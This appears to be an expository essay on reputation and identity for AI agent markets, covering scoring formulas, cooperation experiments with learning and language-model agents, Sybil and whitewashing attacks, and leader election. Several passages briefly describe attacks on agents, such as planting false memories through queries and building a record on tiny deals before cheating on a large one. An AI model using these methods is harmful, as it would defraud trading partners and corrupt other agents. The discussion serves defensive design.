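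*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn uses a modified beta formula. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, and scores based on little evidence stay close to 1/2. A supplier with ten new perfect ratings would score 0.82. Without further ratings, its score would fall to 0.72 after three days and 0.63 after six. A single rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Reducing the weight of old ratings helps the score reflect changes in a supplier's quality, but it also lets a cheat recover its score by waiting.

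Cairn's formula treats all raters alike. EigenTrust, an algorithm designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters that themselves have a high standing. Each agent divides one unit of trust among its peers according to its good experiences with them. If cᵢⱼ is the share that agent i gives to agent j, then j's score is

tⱼ = c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ.

The scores depend on one another, so the algorithm starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

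Suppose A gives half its trust to B and half to C, while C gives half to A and half to D. B and D give all of theirs to A. The scores settle at 4/9 for A, 2/9 each for B and C, and 1/9 for D. C and D each receive half of one agent's trust, but C scores twice as high because its supporter, A, has twice the score of D's supporter, C.

EigenTrust scores add up to 1, so they rank agents without showing how reliable any of them is. The best supplier in a market full of cheats can still get a high score. A cheat and an unknown newcomer may both score zero, whereas the beta formula gives the newcomer 1/2 and a repeated cheat much less. EigenTrust also reserves some weight for agents that the designer trusts in advance, because a clique that praises only its own members could otherwise gain high scores. Neither formula detects whether ten raters are ten separate agents, a problem covered in a later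 section.

### Do learning agents use a reputation system?

Agents may ignore reputations even if the judging rule is sound. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) describes groups of ten agents trained by Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns to estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and a central authority applied stern judging. When helping gave the partner five times what the helper gave up, the agents cooperated barely more than they did under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. A model in which agents copy successful peers had predicted about 70% cooperation. Even when the partner gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%.

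One reason is that universal defection remains stable. If no agent consults the records, a good record brings no benefit, so no agent has a reason to earn one. The agents also have to work out what the records mean. The system marked each agent only with 1 or 0, and in some experiments part of the group learned to help agents marked 1 while the rest learned to help those marked 0.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they included some agents with a fixed strategy of helping only partners with a good record. When these made up 20% of the group, the others reliably learned to cooperate. Second, they gave each agent an extra reward based on how well its strategy would do against itself, which raised cooperation to at most 75%. With the two remedies combined, 5% fixed agents were enough to bring cooperation to at least 90%. But when the agents also had to learn how to judge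 one another, cooperation reached only 80%, even with the extra reward and 50% fixed agents. These agents usually settled on image scoring, which they could apply without agreeing about the partner's record.

Later results are more encouraging. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, found that stern judging can sustain cooperation among Q-learners. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 Q-learners. They came to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but always ended in mutual defection under image scoring and shunning. Once enough agents took records into account, the rest quickly did too. This took fewer agents under stern judging than under simple standing.

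Chiva Gil attributes the better results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. His agents saw their own record as well as their partner's, while Anastassacos and colleagues' agents based their decisions only on the partner's. An agent that can't see its own record will find it hard to learn that a good one brings better treatment. If this explains the difference, a designer can improve a reputation system by showing agents their own records.

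Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the central judge. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. Every agent learned both how to act and how to rate its neighbours. An agent's reputation P, a running average of these ratings between 0 and 1, affected its reward:

r = βrₑ + (1 − β)Prₑ.

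Here rₑ is the payoff from the game and β is the share of it that doesn't depend on reputation. An agent with the worst reputation keeps only that share.

In a severe prisoner's dilemma, 98% of the agents cooperated under this method, but none did when they could see reputations that didn't affect their rewards. In a milder version, 95% cooperated when they could see reputations, even though these didn't affect their rewards. Seeing reputations can therefore be enough when the temptation to defect is small, but the strongest result required control over the agents' rewards, which the operator of an open market doesn't have. The agents also kept the same neighbours throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that strangers would cooperate.

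The researchers varied how strongly each agent tried to match other agents' ratings. Agents cooperated most when agreement counted a little. They cooperated less when agreement counted as much as their own results, especially in the hardest version of the game tested.

### Language-model agents that assess one another

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents describe their peers' conduct in words. After each encounter, an agent assesses itself and writes an assessment of its partner, which it gives a score from −1 to 1. It can then gossip about the partner to another agent, which updates its own assessment of that partner. Agents use these assessments to decide which peers to stay connected to.

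The researchers tested groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some told to put the group first and others to put themselves first. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or made investment deals in which one side could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end of the experiments.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
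|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Assessments but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

RepuNet clearly helped, but removing gossip reduced cooperation by only two to four percentage points, even though agents then knew only what they had learned from their own encounters. Most of the benefit therefore came from first-hand assessments, probably because agents in such a small group could meet often. Remembering past events wasn't enough to produce this benefit, since agents with neither gossip nor assessments could still do that. In the energy-saving experiment, Ren, Fu and colleagues also found that about 90% of the gossip was positive, so an agent relying on it would have received few warnings.

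*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of shared reputation, because no two agents in its main experiment met more than once. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 5. The partner then sent a public message about the agent's behaviour in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoffs and ran the game with eight language models.

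Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, all eight helped between 60% and 100% of the time. Since the cost was a fifth of the benefit, helping could be rational only if a payoff one round later counted for at least 0.2 of a payoff now. The researchers tested values of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1 for this weight. Four of the models show how differently they responded:

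| How often agents helped | No gossip | Gossip, 0.99 | Gossip, 0.5 | Gossip, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

The two reasoning models at the top almost stopped helping when the weight fell below the threshold, as the theory predicts for self-interested agents. GPT-4o mini kept helping even when it lost by doing so. That is good for the agents it deals with, but it resembles the indiscriminate helpers that let defectors return in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

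When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which was positive, much as the Q-learners had struggled to agree on what the marks meant. Even with this explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip. A message such as "others should be wary of trusting them" includes both a judgement and advice on how to act. This may help explain why reputation worked less well in CoopEval, where agents saw lists of past actions without any judgement of them.

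Chard and colleagues tested Cairn, the rating service described above, in simulations and on real data. When most raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. The system identified almost all agents that always gave wrong answers when partners were chosen at random, but hardly any when agents refused to deal with anyone scoring below 0.5, because nobody then produced new evidence about low-scoring agents. Refusing may still protect the agents that do it, but an honest agent with an unlucky start could find it hard to recover. A market might therefore send a few small orders to low-rated suppliers to keep its information up to date.

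Warnings were also hard to find, so an agent that finds no complaints about a tool shouldn't conclude that there are none. The researchers tested Cairn's search on 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. They described a task and checked whether the search listed the tool or source that an agent had used for it. The first five results included it 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative.

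Popularity is a poor substitute for such ratings. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes, which suggests that popularity doesn't reflect comment quality. However, an agent that writes well-argued comments may still not keep its side of a bargain.

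### What a shared record leaves out

A shared score averages ratings from all of an agent's partners, though the agent may treat some differently from others. Suppose a supplier delivers all 80 orders from large customers correctly but only 10 of 20 orders from small ones. The beta formula gives it 91/102, or 0.89. A small customer using only its own experience would arrive at a score closer to 0.5. Separate scores for different kinds of customer would help, but each would be based on fewer orders. Cairn keeps written explanations as well as scores, and lets raters score accuracy, speed, cost and other qualities separately.

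A shared score also preserves someone else's judgement of an act. If a supplier withheld parts from a customer that hadn't paid, image scoring would lower the supplier's score, and a later reader who saw only the score couldn't correct that judgement. A record of the act and its circumstances would let readers judge it afresh, but it would take longer to read, and the models in CoopEval did worse with longer records.

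First-hand memory is also harder for others to corrupt. An agent knows whether its own order arrived but has to trust reports about other orders, and an error in a shared registry misleads everyone who consults it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents kept a private memory alongside the public gossip. When two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism, the more capable models compared these messages with their own experience and gave less weight to the false ones. Only agents that can recognise peers they have dealt with before can make this check.

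An agent can also combine the two sources numerically. The small customer could start with the shared score of 0.89 and give it the weight of ten deals. If half of its own orders then fail, its estimate falls to about 0.70 after ten orders and 0.58 after forty. The shared record matters most at the first meeting, when the customer has no experience of its own, and personal memory counts for more with each deal between the two.

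## What if an agent can copy, change or discard its identity?

A supplier can escape a bad record by dropping the name attached to it and registering again, because buyers then see a newcomer with no record. Computer scientists call this whitewashing, and people did it long before AI agents did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her, she joined another.

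Suppose buyers treat every newcomer as honest until it cheats. With the payoffs used so far, an honest supplier gets 2 points per order, while one that cheats every time and returns under a new name gets 3. Refusing to deal with agents that have bad records no longer deters cheating, because a cheater's bad record stays with its old name.

### Making newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick propose making a new name worth less than an old one. Established agents deal fairly with each other but cheat newcomers. A newcomer that accepts this and deals fairly anyway counts as established from the next round. One that retaliates remains a newcomer, so it only postpones the round in which it must deal fairly while being cheated.

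An established agent that cheats another gets 3 points instead of 2, but it then has to return as a newcomer and gets 0 in its next round instead of 2. If another round follows with probability δ, the agent gains 1 point immediately and loses an expected 2δ, so cheating brings no net gain when δ is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same for two agents that always deal with each other.

This threshold is a little too low for a real market, because the returning cheat may meet another newcomer. The two then deal fairly and get 2 each. With its old name, the cheat could have exploited that newcomer for 3 points, so it loses one point here and not two. In a large market where a share 1 − δ of the agents leaves after each round and newcomers replace them, the expected loss is

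δ[(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 2] = δ(1 + δ),

which reaches 1 when δ is about 0.62.

Honest newcomers lose points too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If δ is above the threshold, the market can reduce this loss by using a public random number to choose only some rounds in which to collect the dues. When δ is 0.9, collecting them in 58% of rounds is enough. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 points in its first round and later recovers half of that from other newcomers. Its net loss is about 0.53 points over an expected stay of ten rounds, or 5% of what the agents gain by cooperating. If agents stay for only five rounds on average, the loss rises to 11%. Easily replaced names therefore do more harm when turnover is high, which matters for AI agents that exist for a single task.

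A gentler rule would be to trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. In theory this gives full cooperation, but like contagious punishment it fails in a large market where agents sometimes cheat by accident, because an accident in almost every round would mean newcomers were almost never trusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than charging dues. An established agent must expect to do enough better than a newcomer that its old name is worth keeping. Cheating newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference, because the newcomer loses two points but the established agent gains one. If new partners began with small orders instead, both sides would lose something.

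Real markets impose milder dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick report that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first.

An explicit entry fee has the same effect. If a new name costs f points, a cheat expects to pay δf, so a fee of 1/δ is enough, or 1.11 points when δ is 0.9. The market can distribute the fees among its members, so the group as a whole loses nothing. But a fee burdens some participants more than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy participants care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. Deterring the wealthy therefore takes a fee of about 111 points, while a poor participant gains only 10 from ten rounds of cooperation. In a market for AI agents, a fee high enough to stop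 a well-funded fraud could keep out a student's agent.

Other ways of making registration harder work poorly for AI agents. Traupman mentions requiring new users to spend computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. But a fraudster with plenty of hardware can supply the computing time, and a puzzle that blocks programs also blocks honest AI agents.

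### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary issues each person a single certified pseudonym for each "arena", such as one marketplace or a family of support groups. Participants cheat anyone who arrives without a certified pseudonym, so everyone has a reason to use one. Newcomers are then treated fairly from their first round, because a cheat can't get a second certified pseudonym to return under.

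The intermediary can certify an identifier without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes her new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies this signature onto the sheet, so the applicant takes out a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen. In the electronic version, she multiplies her new public key by a random number before sending it, then removes that factor from the signed result. The intermediary could still match an application to a new identifier that appears minutes later, so a careful applicant waits a random period before using hers.

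All this depends on knowing that two applicants are different people. Someone could borrow a friend's real identity to obtain a second name. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee gets one virtual persona. AI agents can't attend in person, so the limit has to apply to the people or companies behind them. An operator with a hundred agents in a market would have either one identifier for all of them or a hundred identifiers linked to one record.

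### One party behind many names

An agent can also use several names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this practice its name. It describes networks that guard against faulty computers by giving several of them the same file to store or the same task to perform. This protection is lost if those computers are really one machine using several names. A purchaser runs the same risk if it asks three inspector agents whether a batch of parts is sound and follows the majority, since anyone who operates two of the inspectors decides the outcome.

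An agent can also inflate its record by inventing customers. Under the beta formula from the previous section, a supplier with good reports from ten invented customers scores 11/12, or 0.92, while an honest supplier with nine good deliveries out of ten scores 0.83. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) attributes the vulnerability of such networks to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

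Douceur asked whether the members of a network could prevent this on their own. Without an authority, they can tell that two identifiers belong to different parties only if the two together do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a member might send each applicant a random number and ask for two more numbers, chosen so that running all three through a scrambling function called a hash gives a result ending in a certain number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking the answer takes a single calculation.

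The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest applicant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that applicant's computing power can pass as 1,000 applicants. All applicants must also solve it at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect as many identities as it likes.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the network accepts anyone with five vouchers, an attacker who gets five names past the puzzle can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. The honest members also have to run their tests at the same time. Otherwise, even an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest member can present a different name to each group of five, gaining 20 names in a network with 100 honest members. In 2002, Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for large networks. They are even less realistic for AI agents, since an operator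 can rent a great deal of computing power for an hour.

Douceur concluded that a large network needs a central authority, though it may already depend on one it didn't set up. Some systems identified computers by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates, and others by keys that a manufacturer builds into the hardware. He warned that a change in how the internet assigned addresses could weaken a storage network that relied on those addresses.

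### Why a better formula isn't enough

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of formulas for ranking agents can't eliminate the influence of fake ratings. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states that no symmetric formula is "rank-sybilproof", even if an attacker can add only one identifier. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so that swapping two agents' names just swaps their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can climb the ranking by adding identifiers. The result excludes trivial formulas, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

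A copying argument shows why this is true when the attacker can add unlimited identifiers. Suppose supplier A ranks above supplier D. D duplicates the whole market, counterfeiting every participant and every rating. The counterfeit of A has the same position among the counterfeits as A has among the real participants, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. D now controls an identifier that ranks level with A.

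Trusted starting points break this symmetry. The agents that EigenTrust's designer trusts in advance haven't rated anyone in the duplicate market, so no trust reaches it. Another method starts from the purchaser. It treats each rating as a pipe, with better ratings as wider pipes, and scores a supplier by the largest flow that can reach it from the purchaser. If the pipes from honest agents to D carry 2 units in total, any identifier that D creates and that is reachable only through D can score at most 2.

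This limits each fake, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that many fakes with modest scores can still bring the attacker a large total benefit. If D creates a hundred identifiers with a score of 2 each, and other agents do a job for each of them, D gets a hundred jobs for the reputation it earned once. They therefore look for formulas that keep the attacker's total benefit within a fixed multiple of what it contributed, however many names it uses. To work out what the attacker has earned, they merge all its identifiers into one and recalculate the score. A market can enforce a similar limit by capping the total weight of the ratings that pass through any one honest agent's link, so that all the fakes behind that link share one limit.

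Deposits instead make each name expensive. If every identifier requires a deposit of 20 points, ten invented customers tie up 200. But if the market always refunds deposits in full, the owner loses only the temporary use of the points, so the market still has to detect the fakes and confiscate their deposits. Certified identifiers avoid this problem if the certifier checks that different names have different owners, which makes it the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

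### What should the identifier name?

A certifier has to define what a single agent is before it can count agents. An identifier could name the model, the running instance, the configuration (the model with its instructions, tools and memory), the operator, or the user the agent acts for.

| The identifier names | Its record helps to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Errors that all copies share | One operator's fraud damages every other operator that uses the model |
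| The instance | Conduct during the present task | The record ends with the task |
| The configuration | Conduct under the same instructions, tools and memory | Every small repair creates an agent without a record |
| The operator | How carefully the operator runs its agents and whether it pays for losses | Good and bad agents share one score |
| The user | Whether this customer pays and keeps agreements | Sellers can link one person's purchases |

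Knowing which model an agent runs on does very little to distinguish it from other agents. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The products differed mainly in how their developers had configured them.

It is harder to decide whether a record should belong to an agent's configuration or to its operator. Suppose a supplier has delivered 90 of 100 orders correctly, which gives it a score of 0.89. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that gets only half the orders right. If the record continues under the same name, the score is still 0.86 after ten more orders and 0.78 after forty. If the record restarts with each new configuration, the score would stay close to the true rate of 0.5, but an operator that only corrects a spelling mistake in its agent's instructions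 would also lose the score it had earned.

A market can keep a record for the operator and one for each configuration. The operator's past score serves as the first estimate for a new configuration, as the shared score did for the small customer in the previous section. If that estimate again carries the weight of ten deals, the supplier's score is 0.70 after ten orders instead of 0.86. Buyers notice the change sooner, and an honest operator doesn't have to start from nothing after every update.

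Copies that share a name can also cheat many buyers at once. Take a supplier that normally handles one order at a time and expects nine more, because δ is 0.9. If it cheats once, it gains one point and loses nine. But if it can start ten copies that take ten orders at once, before any buyer has reported a problem, it can gain ten points by cheating on all of them and still lose only nine. A registry could prevent this by limiting how many orders an agent may have open at the same time, according to how much it stands to lose.

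### Can language-model agents have a reputation at all?

Hu and colleagues believe that reputation is the wrong tool for language-model agents, no matter what the identifier refers to. In their account, reputation is a feedback loop: an agent behaves well because its record affects how much business it gets. The loop requires an agent that persists, behaves consistently, is deterred by punishment and can't easily replace itself. They give four reasons for thinking that language-model agents lack these properties.

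An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions or tools overnight without changing its name. The agent's character also depends on what it reads. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Using a model doesn't change the numbers it learned in training, so the agent keeps its memories in separate notes, which its operator can erase or edit. Outsiders can tamper with these memories too. In one attack Hu and colleagues describe, they planted false memories in agents by sending them queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. An operator can also copy an agent at almost no cost and replace a punished copy in seconds.

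An agent that can copy, change or discard its identity has been compared to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose credit score is attached to one name although different personality states may have signed the contracts. Courts have considered holding each personality state responsible, treating the states as symptoms, or holding the body responsible, and haven't settled on an answer. The third option isn't available for software, because its identities don't share a body.

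Hu and colleagues also list ways to exploit a record. An operator can earn a good name and then run a worse agent under it, or drop a bad name and start again. It can also build a record in hours by completing many tiny deals, then cheat on a large one. After 200 correct deliveries worth $1 each, the beta formula gives a supplier a score of 0.995, although those deliveries are weak evidence of how it will handle a $10,000 order. Buyers can guard against this by weighting past deals by value.

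Some parts of the argument are less convincing than others. Hu and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick as proof that cooperation "collapses" when pseudonyms cost nothing, but Friedman and Resnick found that much of it survives, though this requires treating newcomers badly. Copying a trusted agent and running it under another name is also less of a threat than it seems, because the copy has no record and buyers who rely on records will treat it as a newcomer.

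An agent can respond to a penalty it expects without ever having suffered one. This is a larger problem for their claim that deterrence fails because a model with fixed weights can't learn from being punished and carries no fear from one session to the next. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, o4-mini nearly always helped when future payoffs mattered enough and almost never when they didn't, although its weights were the same. But it had instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, so its reason to protect its reputation came from whoever wrote them, which in a market is normally the operator.

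A record can also be useful when the agent it describes doesn't respond to it. The suppliers in the first section never changed their conduct, yet the purchaser nearly doubled its earnings by remembering which of them were honest. Buyers need only some assurance that the agent they deal with today works like the one that earned the record. Interchangeable parts threaten that assurance, and I think they are a much more serious problem than the agent's lack of a body.

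Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies also have no bodies, and their staff and suppliers change, yet their reputations work. Their reply bears on who should carry the record. They argue that a company's reputation rests on people, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. That is a good answer, but it also applies to an AI agent whose operator loses business when the agent cheats.

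The other objection is that sanctions can fall on the operator instead. The paper accepts this for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators, but predicts that it will fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have known little about what happened or had little control over it. It fails completely when nobody is behind the agent, as when another agent created it or it was abandoned but is still running. Some agents already control their own cryptocurrency wallets.

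These cases limit where operator sanctions work, but a market can often exclude them. It can admit only agents whose registered operator has accepted liability in advance, including for work its agents pass on. An agent without an operator could still leave a deposit, and one that controls a wallet has assets to lose. Hu and colleagues mention a related proposal for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that AI systems run and people own, which could hold property and answer for damage in court. An open network that cannot refuse entry has none of these options, and the pessimism of Hu and colleagues seems justified there.

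They also doubt that better models will help. Safer training may make an agent's character more stable, but it doesn't stop the operator from replacing its parts or copying it. Models that keep learning might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so old records would be less useful for predicting it.

Hu and colleagues recommend replacing reputation with controls that act before or during a deal. One control cryptographically ties an agent's identifier to its configuration, so that any change leads to a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. This makes reputation more reliable but doesn't replace it, since the agent must still have a reputation to reset. Other controls monitor the agent's actions and stop it automatically if it departs from its declared behaviour. Monitoring can detect that a supplier's agent has used a forbidden tool, but not that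 the supplier's parts are poorly made.

### What current identifiers prove

Most existing designs give a buyer less proof about an agent than the buyer might assume. Under Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different companies exchange messages, an agent presents a card describing what it can do. The agent's developer writes the card, and the protocol deliberately hides the agent's inner workings. Even if the buyer can confirm where the card came from, it is still only the developer's own description of the agent.

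ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to Hu and colleagues, it ties an agent's identity to a wallet address. A signature from that wallet proves that the same key is still in use, and the blockchain preserves the wallet's ratings. But the operator can replace the agent behind the wallet and keep the ratings.

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose can also carry information useful to an investigator, such as safety certifications, the deployer's name and a history of incidents. Hu and colleagues object to comparing them to aircraft registration, because engineers can inspect an aircraft and must recertify it after modifying it, whereas an operator can alter an agent without leaving a trace. The objection is fair, but it concerns how often someone checks the agent. A certificate that named the agent's configuration and expired when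 the configuration changed would come much closer to the aviation model.

Proofs of configuration let an operator show that it is running a particular program without revealing the program. The prototype by Zhang and colleagues is too slow to do this for every message, but a buyer could ask for a proof before a large order. Even a perfect proof doesn't settle what the identifier should cover. If it includes the agent's memory, it changes with every conversation, but if it doesn't, an attacker can change the agent's behavior through its memory without affecting the proof.

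No common standard had emerged by the spring of 2026. One draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, counts more than thirty individual proposals from 2025 and 2026 on agent protocols, covering identity, discovery and the transport of messages. Anyone can submit such a draft, so the number shows interest rather than agreement. The IETF held a session on this work in March 2026. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session's purpose as summarising the efforts, including those at other standards bodies, and identifying what the IETF could take on. The organisers did not intend the session to form a working group, the body that would normally write a standard.

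### The cost to users' privacy

A lasting identifier lets others link everything an agent does under it, including what a personal assistant does for its user. Friedman and Resnick give the examples of an Alcoholics Anonymous member who doesn't want his comments in the group connected with those he makes elsewhere, and of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys. If one agent handled all of a person's affairs under one name, sellers could compare records and reconstruct much of that person's life.

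Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring agents differs from monitoring people, because agents have no relevant interest in privacy and the monitor checks only whether they behave as declared. This may hold for a supplier's agent, but a log of an assistant's searches, payments and appointments contains information about its user, even if the monitor uses it only to check the assistant's behaviour.

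Using a separate identifier in each arena reduces the exposure but makes fraud easier. A cheat with a different name in each of ten markets has ten chances to defraud others, but it would have only one if a single arena covered all ten. Friedman and Resnick ask whether an arena should cover eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies, all of eBay, or every auction site on the internet. They expect people to choose narrower arenas for sensitive matters.

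Buyers and sellers don't always need the same kind of identifier. If a customer's agent pays in advance, the seller has little reason to know its history, so the agent can use a new identifier for each purchase. The seller needs a lasting identifier because it could take the money and send nothing. This arrangement allows a record of the seller's conduct to be kept without tracking individual customers.

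### Proving a claim instead of building a record

Often a buyer needs to know only one fact about a supplier, such as whether it has insurance, and not its whole history. A verifiable credential can prove that fact. The insurer signs a statement about the supplier, the supplier shows it to the buyer, and the buyer checks the signature. A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. It could show that the policy covers at least $1 million without disclosing the exact amount or the rest of the contract. Friedman and Resnick's certificate is an early example of the same idea. It proves that the holder has obtained only one such identifier in this arena without revealing who the holder is.

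Such proofs are most useful to newcomers. An honest supplier that opened this morning can't show a hundred good deliveries, but it may be able to show that an insurer will refund the buyer if the parts are bad. The buyer then has less reason to demand a low price or late payment. Part of the problem moves to the insurer, which has to judge a supplier without a record and will probably want to know who is behind it.

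A signature proves only that the issuer made a statement, so the buyer also has to trust the issuer to tell the truth. And proof of an agent's current state doesn't guarantee how it will behave later. A supplier might prove which model it runs and under what instructions, but that model may still handle one order well and the next one badly.

For some tasks, the buyer can check the result. If an agent offers to factor a large number, the buyer can check the factors by multiplying them, so it hardly matters who the agent is or what it did before. Machine parts are harder to check. A laboratory's signed report covers only the parts it tested, and the supplier may ship different ones. If a defect appears only after months of use, no test on delivery will reveal it, so the buyer has to rely on the supplier's record or on someone who will pay for the damage.

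## Which coordination tasks require agents to be told apart?

The purchaser needed to tell suppliers apart because some might cheat. Agents that share a goal don't have this problem, but they may still need labels to divide up the work.

Suppose two identical delivery robots reach a doorway from opposite sides. Only one can pass at a time, and it doesn't matter which goes first. Both run the same program and detect a free doorway with a robot on the far side, so they either both go and collide or both wait. After a collision, both back away, detect the same scene again and repeat the same action.

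If two robots reason alike from the same observations, a cleverer program won't help them decide which goes first. They need a difference between them and a rule that uses it, such as "the northbound robot goes first" or "robot 1 goes before robot 2". With the second rule, each robot needs to know only its own number and doesn't have to recognise the other robot or remember meeting it.

Other tasks reward agents for acting alike, as when two robots have to lift a table at the same moment. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) analyses which rewards require agents to behave differently. One example is a reward under which only one agent should pursue each goal, as in the doorway task.

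### Why identical processors can't choose a leader

Angluin proved a general version of the doorway problem in a 1980 paper on processors without names. In leader election, exactly one processor must record that it is the leader, and every other processor must record that it is not. Suppose the processors form a ring, work in step and run the same deterministic program (one that uses no random numbers).

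*Leader Election*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that identical processors cannot elect a leader deterministically. All processors start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they finish the round in the same state too. If one declares itself leader in round 50, they all do. This holds even if the processors know how many of them there are.

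Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* recounts Angluin's argument, which uses a ring of four processors. Opposite processors are always in the same state, so whenever one declares itself leader, the one opposite does too.

Whether processors can choose a leader depends on the shape of the network as well as on whether they have names. In a star, the central processor has more connections than the rest, so it can lead without a name. In a ring, unique numbers are enough, because the processor with the highest number can lead.

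### Tossing a coin

The robots can also break the tie by each tossing a coin, entering on heads and waiting on tails. Half the time the results differ and one robot gets through. Otherwise they toss again. The chance that they are still tied after k tosses each is (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1/8 after three tosses and less than one in a thousand after ten. They need two tosses each on average, although no fixed number guarantees success.

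Itai and Rodeh's method does the same for a ring. In each phase, every remaining processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number of processors remaining. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, and all processors count the tokens that pass. If there is one token, its sender is the leader. If there are several, only their senders continue, and if there are none, the same processors try again. This takes two phases on average with two processors and about 2.44 in a very large ring. But each token travels all the way round, so a ring of 100 needs roughly 244 time steps on average.

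The processors have to know the size of the ring, because the tokens look alike and a processor can recognize its own only by counting steps. Itai and Rodeh proved that if the processors know nothing about the size, no method that always stops can find it with any guaranteed chance of being right. By luck, part of a huge ring can behave exactly like a small ring for long enough to mislead a processor there, and a large enough ring almost certainly contains such a part. The processors can't reliably elect a leader either, because a leader could measure the ring by sending a message round it. But it is enough for them to know that the size is at least some number N and less than 2N.

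Language models make random choices when they generate text, but this may not be enough to make identical agents act differently. *DPBench* (2026) tested five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a version of the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. If they all pick up one fork at once, nobody can eat. With the default prompt, the agents got stuck in 90% of 30 runs. With an extra paragraph telling them to randomise when they committed to a fork, they never got stuck in 20 runs. However, their throughput was only 0.275, compared with 0.733 under a prompt that had them take the forks in a set order. That order requires labels only on the forks, so the agents don't need to be told apart.

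### One network for many agents

Designers of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems often create the doorway problem themselves through parameter sharing, in which all agents use one neural network. This makes training faster because the network learns from every agent's experience. But agents that share a network and see the same thing choose their actions with the same probabilities.

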